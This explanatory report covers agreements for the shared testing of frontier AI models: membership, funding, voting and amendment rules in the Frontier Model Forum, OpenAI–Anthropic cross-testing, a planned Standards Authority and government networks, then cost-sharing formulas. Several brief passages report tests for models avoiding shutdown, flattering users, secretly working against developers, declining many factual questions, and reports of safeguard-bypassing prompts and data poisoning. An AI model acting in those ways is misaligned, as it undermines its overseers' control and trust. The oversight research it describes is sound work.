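# Agreements for the shared evaluation of frontier AI models and how their terms can change

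## What is an evaluation consortium, and what does its founding agreement fix?

An evaluation consortium is a standing arrangement in which several AI companies or independent testing bodies test advanced AI models jointly or under common rules. Its members agree at the outset who belongs, who pays, how they vote and what anyone may do with the results. Two early proposals for such a consortium date from 2023, and in autumn 2026 some of the largest companies were still negotiating many of the same issues.

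Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the most capable level of their time. Legislators need a measurable definition, so they have tied the label to the amount of computation used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. A model between those two figures counts as a frontier model under European law but not under the state laws, which makes it harder to decide which companies belong in a consortium.

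An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers may check whether a model can break into a computer network, or spend weeks writing prompts to get past its safeguards, which practitioners call red teaming. Developers are the companies that train frontier models, and evaluators are bodies that test models they did not build. Britain's AI Security Institute is a public evaluator that tests the most powerful models before their release, and in October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

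Private evaluators depend on developers for access. In late 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they can get saved copies of a model from partway through training, source code, training data and time with the engineers. Without a law to compel access, evaluators need the developer's agreement to get any of this, and what they can offer in return is expertise and credibility.

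### Why test together?

Developers already test their own models, so the case for joint testing has to rest on something that separate testing gets wrong.

The most obvious reason to pool evaluation work may be to avoid wasted effort. Few people can design a good test for deception in a language model, and without a common plan they may all build the same one. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, worried that half the evaluators could end up studying deception while none studied long-horizon planning or the concentration of power. They wanted somebody to choose which work to repeat, since the science is immature and results should be checked independently. Pooling also helps small developers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that shared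 computing power would keep safety work from losing priority when resources are short.

Results are also hard to compare. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, evaluators in 2023 had no shared definitions and no common standard for reporting. If two companies each announce that a model has no dangerous skill in biology, their tests may have differed considerably in difficulty, and a legislator has no way to tell.

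A developer's own tests also have blind spots, because the people who test a model often share assumptions with the people who trained it. A rival's team will try things the developer's testers didn't think of. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each using its own internal evaluations. Felstead criticizes the exercise for covering only models already released to the public, since any warning about them would come late.

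The highest-stakes reason for a consortium is the pressure to test less than one's rivals. Suppose the law requires every new model to pass an evaluation by an accredited body, and the developer picks the body. An evaluator with lower standards gives the developer less trouble for the same certificate, so developers increasingly choose the least rigorous evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that evaluators who find few problems see less need to invest in finding them, so their skills slowly decline. Developers also put similar pressure on each other, since a competitor can release first while they test thoroughly.

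This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite press reports of pressure inside Facebook and Google, which do not establish that developers shop around for lax evaluators. The argument also depends on wider participation in a consortium than the others do. Two companies can avoid duplicating work whatever everyone else does, but they cannot stop a race if a third company stays outside and releases sooner.

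### Three forms

The smallest form of joint testing is a pair of developers who test each other's models, as in the 2025 pilot exercise. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported talks on a legally binding successor, under which each company would test the other's commercial models through the ordinary programming interface. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had fallen through at the contracts stage. Two developers need no voting rule, because nothing happens unless both agree.

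An industry body is a separate organisation that several companies set up and fund. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports independent safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing scheme. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to go further with a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models before release. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they modelled the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. An organisation like this must pay staff and satisfy more than two members, so it needs a budget and a way to settle disagreements.

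Governments can also link their own testing institutes into a network, in which the institutes agree on methods or examine the same model side by side. The institutes spend public money and answer to ministers, but they do not own the models, so they need either the developers' consent or a legal power to demand access.

A consortium can mix different kinds of members. The 2023 consortium proposal puts developers and evaluators into one organisation, which makes the rules difficult because some members would be examining the products of others.

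### What the founding agreement fixes

The founding agreement is the contract or charter that creates the consortium. It has to settle membership, cost shares, decision rules, the use of results, and amendment and exit. For example, suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, set up a joint testing team that costs $12 million a year.

The founding agreement first fixes who the members are, because the other terms depend on it. Alder, Birch and Cedar could list themselves by name, or admit any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Members need not have equal rights. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that members without a conflict of interest might make decisions and write standards, while those with a real or apparent conflict would be passive members. Under that rule, Alder, Birch and Cedar could all join, but none could vote on how to test its own model.

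A cost share is the part of the joint cost that one member pays, in money or in kind (such as staff or computing time). Suppose Alder pays $6 million, Birch $4 million and Cedar $2 million. Each judges whether that is a good deal by comparing its share with its stand-alone cost, which is what it would pay for the same testing without the consortium. If the stand-alone costs are $9 million, $6 million and $3 million, every member saves a third.

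The decision rule is the number or weight of votes that a proposal needs. Under unanimity any single member can block, so Cedar alone could stop a new test of hacking skills. A qualified majority requires more than half of the votes but not all of them. If votes follow cost shares and a proposal needs three-quarters, Alder and Birch hold ten of the twelve votes and can adopt the test over Cedar's objection. The agreement also needs a default outcome for when the members fail to decide. Usually the existing terms continue, so a member that likes them and can block proposals can keep them by voting no.

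Rules on the use of results cover who sees them, who may publish them and what a developer must do after a bad result. Under the failed deal between OpenAI and Anthropic, Rai reports, neither company would have kept the data it gathered from the other's models. Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is looser. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish them. A stricter rule would require a developer to stop training a model that failed an evaluation.

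The amendment rule is the decision rule for changing the founding agreement, and it can be stricter than the rule for everyday business. Our three developers might choose new tests by a three-quarters vote but require a unanimous vote to change any member's share of the costs. Exit terms set the conditions for leaving. Birch, for example, might have to give a year's notice and pay its share of the costs for that year.

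A member's outside option is what it can get by leaving, and this limits what the other members can ask of it. At the start, all three companies do better inside the consortium than outside it, so they don't need a court to keep them there. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when every member prefers, at each moment, to keep it. Whether this one stays self-enforcing depends on how the figures change.

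### Two proposals from 2023

The field was very small when Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote. Their list of outside evaluators, which they did not claim was complete, had six names. Only one established evaluator, the RAND Corporation, had what they considered a strong record of objective research, and the others had close ties to the companies whose models they tested. They put this lack of diversity and independence at the top of their list of problems, along with the races, misplaced effort and missing standards already described. They added that nobody had worked out a joint response if a test found something dangerous, that evaluators might not be able to keep up as more companies trained larger models, and that the tests had flaws, such as bias among human testers. The abstract of the shorter version, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, keeps three of these problems: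 too few kinds of evaluator, misplaced effort, and races to the bottom.

The proposed remedy was a consortium that would act as an intermediary between developers, evaluators and governments. A developer would apply to it before training a new model. The consortium would classify the proposed system, mainly by the scale of the training run, as either "frontier", which needs the most cautious testing, or "fringe", which is a generation behind. It could then assign the evaluators and set their fees, so that evaluators could not win work from developers by being lenient. The International Civil Aviation Organization is a precedent for including testers and those they test in one organisation. It employs auditors who inspect the aviation systems of its member countries.

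The paper is much less definite about governance. It names four values (independence, inclusivity, transparency and international cooperation) without recommending a single best structure. The only voting rule it discusses is that of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each state's annual contribution depends on its gross domestic product but every state has one vote. Larger contributors have at times sought influence in proportion to their payments, but have largely failed. The paper treats this as a sign that the right design can separate control from funding. The example is hopeful, but the comparison is loose because a CERN member does not hand over its most valuable product for the other members to inspect, and so has less reason to care how a vote goes.

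The proposal also suggests borrowing CERN's division of labour, in which funders and states decide on broad aims and budgets while researchers run daily operations. The founding members would have to agree on the initial standards by consensus. After that, the discovery of a dangerous new capability would trigger new or revised standards. The proposal therefore has a procedure for updating the tests, but it has little more than a remark about updating the consortium's own rules, which is that the governance mechanisms will have to adjust as the regulatory tasks change. The section does not specify who would adjust them, or by what vote.

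In the same year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes what developers should do when a model fails an evaluation. Felstead describes the scheme in five steps. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Everyone then investigates and puts precautions in place. Work resumes only once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

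Alaga and Schuett offered four versions, which differ in what makes developers comply. In the weakest, developers promise nothing and only public pressure pushes them to pause. In another, they sign a contract with each other to hire an outside tester, tell each other about failures, and pause. In the strongest, the law requires them to pause.

The remaining version is the closest to an evaluation consortium. Each developer signs its own agreement with a shared auditor, who tests every frontier model that developer builds. Each promises to pause certain work if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. If the auditor reports that Birch's model has failed, Alder and Cedar must also pause that work, although neither has signed anything with Birch.

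The developers don't vote in this design, because the auditor's finding decides. Alder could also renegotiate with the auditor alone and leave the other contracts untouched. But Birch presumably accepted a duty to pause because Alder had accepted the same one, and it would lose what it bargained for if Alder quietly obtained softer terms. A careful Birch would therefore insist at the start on a say in Alder's contract, so amendments would still need common consent.

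Some companies have since adopted part of this idea. In December 2026, six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It is unclear from the White House statement whether they will share one.

Both proposals concentrate on starting an arrangement and say much less about how it would work years later. In the example of the three developers, suppose that after two years Alder has fallen behind and could buy all the testing it needs elsewhere for $4 million, while Cedar has built the most capable model in the world and would have to spend $10 million on its own. Alder still pays $6 million and Cedar still pays $2 million. Alder asks for new shares, but the agreement requires Cedar's consent, and Cedar has an obvious reason to refuse.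 But if the agreement had let the two larger members reset the shares whenever they liked, Cedar would have had good reason not to join while it was small. Can any set of rules let the terms change as the members' positions change, without letting whichever members are strong that year dictate them?

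## Which shared-testing arrangements exist, and who decides and pays in them?

Most of the shared-testing arrangements in place at the end of 2026 have public membership lists, and some have disclosed funding sources, but hardly any has a published voting rule or procedure for changing its terms. Several do not need a vote because they are contracts between two parties or promises that each company carries out by itself. In those cases, whoever owns the model or runs the tests usually has control.

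### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to a standing consortium of developers. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, although it states that it does not lobby. Its mandates are to identify good safety practices, advance the science behind them, and help companies, governments, universities and civil society share safety information. They do not include testing members' models, so the Forum is more a consortium for research and information sharing than for evaluation.

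For membership purposes, the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so the threshold rises as models improve. Member firms fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the operating board that oversees its executive director. The Forum's public description of its governance omits the size of the fees, whether every firm pays the same, how the board votes and who can amend the rules.

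An outsider cannot tell which companies have to agree before the Forum acts, because a board of member representatives could decide by simple majority, by unanimity or by votes weighted by fees. With six members and one vote each, a simple majority would let any four companies adopt a rule that the other two dislike, while a unanimity requirement would let any one company block it.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information about risks from frontier AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members can report vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards or a way of poisoning its training data. They can also report threats, such as a group trying to break into a model and the methods it uses. The agreement covers dangerous capabilities too, including skill at offensive hacking, help with biological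 weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own.

This kind of agreement is easier to sign than one on joint testing, because a company can warn its rivals about an attack without letting them examine its models. The burden may still be uneven, since the developer with the most capable model will often be the first to encounter a new dangerous capability. That developer therefore has the most to report and may learn the least from the others. The Forum intends to refine the scheme and published a progress update in February 2026, but its summary gives no procedure for changing the agreement.

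### Cross-testing between OpenAI and Anthropic

Two developers can test each other's models without a board or a shared budget. In their 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could run its tests. Presumably each company paid for its own work.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models mainly for bad tendencies, such as flattering the user, trying to avoid being shut down, or helping with harmful requests. It found the reasoning model o3 at least as well behaved as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to get past their safeguards, and avoided making up facts. The Claude models did well on conflicting instructions and less well at resisting attacks. In the factual tests they declined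 to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. The two companies looked for rather different faults, which gives some support to the idea that a rival's testers notice things a developer's own testers miss.

Neither company has announced the binding agreement that was meant to follow, and reports differ on what happened to it. Rai described the negotiations as continuing in September 2026. But two other accounts of the same original report, 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞* and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, place the talks between the companies and their lawyers earlier in the year. The original headline, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, also suggests that the talks were over. According to 聯合新聞網, it was unclear whether the companies had concluded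 a deal. Ehsan reported that they had abandoned it, but took this from a podcast that gave no reason, so this is unconfirmed.

The proposed terms excluded unreleased models, so any warning would again have come after release. Paying customers can already use the companies' APIs, so the contract would mainly have given each side permission to attack the other's models.

Ehsan offers two conjectures about why such a deal might fail. The first is that a tester could use a strong model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is called distillation. This worry seems weak here, since a rival could gather answers as an ordinary customer, and the proposed terms prohibited testers from keeping them.

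The second reason, legal liability, is more persuasive. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a dangerous flaw and OpenAI released the model anyway, anyone harmed by the model could use the warning in court. A company that stays out of cross-testing avoids creating that record. Ehsan concludes that a voluntary scheme is unstable and that only a rule imposed on everyone would remove the disadvantage of joining. That may go too far, because the Forum's members have voluntarily agreed to share information about vulnerabilities. Still, the liability risk explains why lawyers would care about who receives a test result and in what form.

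### The planned Standards Authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have more to decide than the Forum. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026, calling for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from anonymous sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and the companies could still change them.

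According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planned Authority would support third-party tests before a model's deployment, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but part of the group doubted that it had enough resources and wanted to add further tests. How the two bodies would divide the work was still open.

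The budget depends heavily on that decision. An organisation that writes standards needs staff and meeting rooms, while one that tests frontier models also needs a lot of computing power. Hassabis, who had a testing organisation in mind, wrote that funding would have to be substantial and would probably come mostly from industry, since the organisation would have to attract excellent engineers and run tests on a large scale. No published plan sets out how the companies would split the cost.

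Membership is also undecided. The working group did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or most developers of open models (those whose trained weights anyone can download). The Authority's standards might apply to these developers later if one of their models reached a certain level of capability. The Authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need testing, so its founders could set a threshold that later applies to Meta without giving Meta any say in it.

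The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, objected to this kind of arrangement in September 2026. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but he called the leading American companies a "cartel" and argued that the real dispute was over who writes the rules and who gets to take part. The Authority's founders could answer part of this objection by giving later members a full vote, including on the threshold, but they have not announced such a rule.

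The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. 李 reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, which is compatible with 李's account. The White House then told the three companies to agree on industry standards before the government did more.

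The Authority is modeled on FINRA, but without government backing it would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal regulator reviews changes to its rules. A developer could refuse to join the Authority or leave after an unwelcome vote, and the published plans include no enforcement powers. The agreement would therefore depend on developers seeing it as in their own interest to join and comply, at least until customers or governments began to insist on membership.

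The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but no launch had been confirmed as of December 2026. The working group had discussed candidates for the leading posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

### Contracts between a developer and an evaluator

Most outside testing of frontier models is done under separate contracts between one developer and one evaluator. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators differ in what each may examine. According to ITPro, Apollo Research gets selected models, some unreleased, along with training data and records of suspicious behaviour. It will judge whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which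 a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI described this work as a first phase.

Publication has been the hardest term to settle. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed within days. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

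Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With a new evaluator, it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports while they establish a working relationship. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information from reports but does not approve them as a whole, and that the evaluator may disclose that OpenAI has made major cuts. At least one existing contract forbids the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

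A consent clause of this kind gives the developer a veto over part of the result. The evaluator can threaten to withdraw, but withdrawing would end its access to the model. Under Anthropic's policy, the terms seem meant to change as an evaluator gains experience, which is rare among these arrangements. But Anthropic apparently decides when an evaluator has gained enough experience, so a new evaluator cannot count on better terms later.

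The companies have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, because they fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a rival. If the bar applied to whole organisations, it would rule out the design in *Coordinated Pausing*, in which one auditor tests every developer's models. If it applied only to individuals, a shared auditor could keep a separate team for each company, but Alder would pay for staff who could not use what they had learned at Birch. The reports do not make clear which version the companies want.

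### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, also works through separate agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed with it in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Those agreements allowed it to examine major new models before and after release. Both companies renegotiated their agreements in 2026.

The changes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the government are the clearest case so far of evaluation agreements changing their terms. Each agreement is between one company and the government, so neither company needed the other's consent to change its own. In a consortium of three, the same change might have needed everyone's approval. The revised terms do not seem to be public, so it is hard to judge whether the companies or the government gained from them.

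Governments also test models together. Ten institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which had "AI Safety Institutes" in its name until late 2025. The network has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in each exercise. It has 29 records instead of 30 because the United States did not take part in the last exercise.

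The researchers distinguished between design authority and infrastructure authority. An institute has design authority if it helps decide what a test measures and how to score it, and infrastructure authority if it controls the computers, data and access to the model. An institute may write the questions but depend on someone else to run them on the model, so the researchers recorded whether each institute in the joint exercises ran any models.

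The first exercise was a small pilot in November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The report does not name the other contributors, so the roles of the remaining seven institutes are unknown.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested models in several languages and on computer security. Singapore and Japan led the language part. Singapore ran the main tests in ten languages on its own platform, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. All the participating institutes could discuss which kinds of harm to look for, but Singapore wrote the guide for the human reviewers and built the tool that calculated the scores. Britain led the security part. Canada, Kenya and South Korea mostly translated, reviewed and analysed material in particular languages.

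In July 2025, Singapore and Britain led the third exercise, which tested AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks). Kenya played a larger part than before. Its staff wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, covering risks that the other members might have overlooked. But Singapore ran those tasks on its platform, and Singapore's framework governed the scoring and analysis.

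Adan and colleagues recorded these roles in the three exercises:

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Not named | Led and ran models | Language work or analysis |
| United States | Led and ran models | Language work or analysis | Did not take part |
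| Australia | Not named | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models |
| France | Not named | Designed new parts | Designed new parts and ran models |
| South Korea | Not named | Language work or analysis | Designed new parts and ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Language work or analysis | Ran models |
| Kenya | Not named | Language work or analysis | Designed new parts |
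| Canada | Not named | Language work or analysis | Language work or analysis |

Institutes ran models in all eight roles where they led an exercise or part of one, but in only five of the fourteen other documented roles. National wealth does not fully explain the difference, since Canada, like Kenya, never ran a model. The records cannot show whether the two countries wanted to run tests but were unable to, or preferred the work they did.

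The evidence is also limited because the published reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail than everyone else's. A missing entry means only that a report did not mention the work. For the second exercise, the evidence is especially thin for the entries on the United States and the EU AI Office. The overall pattern still seems credible because the reports are quite specific about who ran the main tests.

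Roles changed between exercises. Japan helped to lead the second but had no leading role in the third, when South Korea and the EU AI Office ran models for the first time. The network can apparently rearrange the work for each project without amending a charter, and a member that had a large role in one exercise has no evident right to keep it. The published accounts of the exercises contain no reference to a voting rule or a common budget. Each institute probably pays for its own work, in which case an institute that can afford the computing is better placed to lead.

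Who controls the scoring can affect the results. In the third exercise, the language models that marked the answers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best able to notice these errors had the least control over the testing tools.

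They do not claim that this caused the errors, and the second exercise gives a reason for caution. Disagreement there was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan was one of the leaders. Helping to lead evidently does not guarantee that the scoring works in a member's own language. Automatic scoring may be unreliable in many languages, whoever builds it.

The language tests in the first two exercises used models whose weights were already public, including Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes therefore avoided one of the main difficulties of an evaluation consortium, which is negotiating with a developer for private access. Their cooperation is weak evidence about whether OpenAI, for instance, would let ten governments examine an unreleased model at the same time.

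Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the model, lead at least one part of the exercise, and have guaranteed rights to analyse and publish the results. These would be useful terms in a founding agreement, but they would make joint testing more expensive. If ten institutes each ran the same model, they would duplicate some of the work they had joined the network to share.

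### When the funder does not decide

A funder can pay for an evaluation without controlling it. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa, funded in several ways. In one of them, Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, tested speech recognition with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. The foundation paid for the computing but had no say in the design, and Sunbird could publish what it liked. Adan and colleagues rated its independence as high.

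Uhura, a set of tests in six African languages, was in a weaker position. African researchers designed it, but they used free credits from OpenAI to test models through the companies' online services. They published independently, yet the companies could have ended their access. The researchers rated the project's independence as partial. None of the twelve projects earned a higher rating through control over the design alone.

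Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team that depends on someone else's computers will score lower almost automatically. The comparison is still useful for drafting an agreement, because an evaluator can report bad news more freely with a grant that the funder cannot withdraw halfway through than with credits that a developer can cancel.

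None of the developers' access programmes that Adan and colleagues examined renews automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic approve access for a particular project, and researchers must apply again when it ends. Most consortia keep their existing terms if the members fail to agree, but in these programmes access ends unless the developer agrees to extend it. This gives the developer a great deal of bargaining power, even if it has promised the researchers complete freedom to publish.

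### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a wider membership than the planned Standards Authority but involves less joint work. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes its commitments as voluntary. Nvidia is an unusual member because it is best known for the chips other companies use to train their models. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the Accord.

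Each company builds its own controls and arranges its own audit. The companies do not have to test one another's models or pay into a common fund. In December 2026 they met administration officials and agreed on dates for the next steps. According to Reuters, each company was to form an internal team and announce a process for putting its controls in place by 31 December, which was also the deadline for hiring an external auditor. The process should help ensure that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for the controls would follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies would aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

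The last commitment is weaker than the others, since a company can aim to hold a meeting and then miss the date. More importantly, each company writes its own standards, so an auditor may find that six companies all comply even though their safeguards differ greatly. The Accord could still create demand for a shared organisation, because companies that must hire auditors may save money by agreeing on what auditors should check. OpenAI has said that its agreements with outside evaluators support its commitments under the Accord.

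The December meeting is also a small example of terms developing after signing. The companies first accepted general commitments and later negotiated dates with the government. Nobody has published a rule for what happens if a company rejects a proposed date. Since the Accord is voluntary, the government would presumably have to persuade that company or proceed with the other five.

### The arrangements compared

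Where the table has "not public", no published account of the arrangement gives the rule.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | Who pays | Who decides, and by what rule | How terms change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (2025) | Members, through fees; amounts not public | Board of member representatives; voting rule not public | Not public |
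| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-testing | The two companies; one pilot in 2025, later deal unconfirmed | Presumably each pays for its own tests | Both must agree | Both must agree |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are founding it; further membership undecided | Probably mostly industry; shares undecided | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's evaluator agreements | OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, separately | Not public | OpenAI controls access and redacts confidential information | Presumably by agreement between OpenAI and the evaluator |
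| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Center with OpenAI and with Anthropic, separately | Not public | The Center and the company concerned | By renegotiation, as in 2026 |
| International network of institutes | Nine countries' institutes and the EU AI Office | Apparently each institute pays for its own work | Lead institutes run the main tests; voting rule not public | Roles change with each exercise; formal rule not public |
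| White House Accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Presumably each company pays for its own controls and audit | Each company carries out its own commitments; no public voting rule | Companies and officials negotiate; formal rule not public |

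## How should members divide the cost, and when do fixed shares fail?

None of the AI arrangements now running has published a full rule for dividing its costs, so anyone who drafts a founding agreement has to borrow one from elsewhere. The usual options are equal shares, shares in proportion to what each member would spend alone, shares by revenue, and a formula from game theory called the Shapley value. These rules can produce very different bills for the same testing. A division that everyone accepts in the first year can give members a reason to leave in the second, even if nobody has behaved badly.

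The new figures for Alder, Birch and Cedar, in millions of dollars, include what each pair would pay for a joint team of two.

| Who tests together | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Alder alone | 10 | 10 |
| Birch alone | 8 | 8 |
| Cedar alone | 6 | 16 |
| Alder and Birch | 14 | 14 |
| Alder and Cedar | 13 | 21 |
| Birch and Cedar | 11 | 20 |
| All three | 18 | 26 |

In year one, three separate teams would cost 24 and a single team costs 18, so the companies save 6 by working together. The cost shares determine how much of that saving each company gets.

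### Equal shares and the core

With equal shares, each company pays 6. The rule is easy to run, and no company has to disclose anything about its finances. But Birch and Cedar together pay 12 and could run a team of two for 11, so they would do better without Alder.

Economists say a division is in the "core" if it covers the whole cost and no member or group of members pays more than it would by testing on its own, so none has a reason to leave. These limits also imply minimum payments. Since Birch and Cedar together will pay at most 11 of the 18, Alder must pay at least 7. Likewise, Birch must pay at least 5 and Cedar at least 4. Equal shares fail because Alder would pay only 6.

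Sometimes no division keeps every pair of companies within its limit. The limits for the three pairs are 14, 13 and 11, which add up to 38. Each company belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' payments add up to twice the total bill, and they can all stay within their limits only if the joint team costs 19 or less. If it cost 20, the companies would still save 4 compared with working separately, but however they divided the bill, some pair would pay less on its own. The founding agreement would then need something besides a cost formula to keep them together, such as a long notice period.

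Shares in proportion to stand-alone cost do better in this example. The joint bill is 75% of what the companies would pay separately, so each pays 75% of its stand-alone cost, which is 7.5 for Alder, 6 for Birch and 4.5 for Cedar. This division is in the core, and it is easy to defend to a board of directors because every company saves the same 25%.

The proportional rule is weak because it ignores whose testing overlaps with whose. Suppose three companies would each pay 10 alone. Alder and Birch build such similar models that one team could test both for 11, while Cedar's model is so unusual that it adds 10 to any team's bill. The three together pay 21, or 7 each under the proportional rule. Alder and Birch then pay 14 between them for testing they could have had for 11 without Cedar.

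### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula that accounts for overlap. If members joined one at a time, each could pay the amount it added to the total cost. That amount would depend on the order in which they joined, so the formula charges each member its average added cost across all possible orders.

If Alder arrives first, it pays 10. If it arrives second, after Birch, the bill rises from 8 to 14 and Alder pays the extra 6. It pays 7 if it arrives second, after Cedar, or last. There are six possible orders, and Alder comes first in two of them and last in two, so its average payment is (10 + 10 + 6 + 7 + 7 + 7) / 6, or 7.83. The same calculation gives 5.83 for Birch and 4.33 for Cedar.

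For any number of members n, write c(S) for the cost of testing the models of a group S. Member i pays:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of members in S, and ! means factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the amount i adds to the group's bill by joining.

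Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets four conditions. The payments cover the whole cost. Two members who always add the same amount to the cost pay the same. A member who adds nothing to the cost pays nothing. If the cost is the sum of two smaller costs, each member pays the same total whether the two are divided separately or together.

The condition about smaller bills makes the formula more practical than it looks, because a consortium can split the cost of each item separately. If all three companies use a testing platform that costs 6, each pays 2 for it. If only Alder and Birch need a biology test that costs 3, they pay 1.5 each and Cedar pays nothing. Someone who finds the imaginary joining orders artificial might still accept this method as ordinary bookkeeping.

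In year one the Shapley shares are in the core. The three pairs pay 13.67, 12.17 and 10.17, each less than the pair would pay on its own. But the formula doesn't guarantee this. If the team of three cost 19 instead of 18, each share would rise by 0.33, and Alder and Birch would pay 14.33 together when they could pay 14 on their own. The only division in the core would then be 8, 6 and 5. A consortium that uses the Shapley value should therefore check that no group would pay less on its own.

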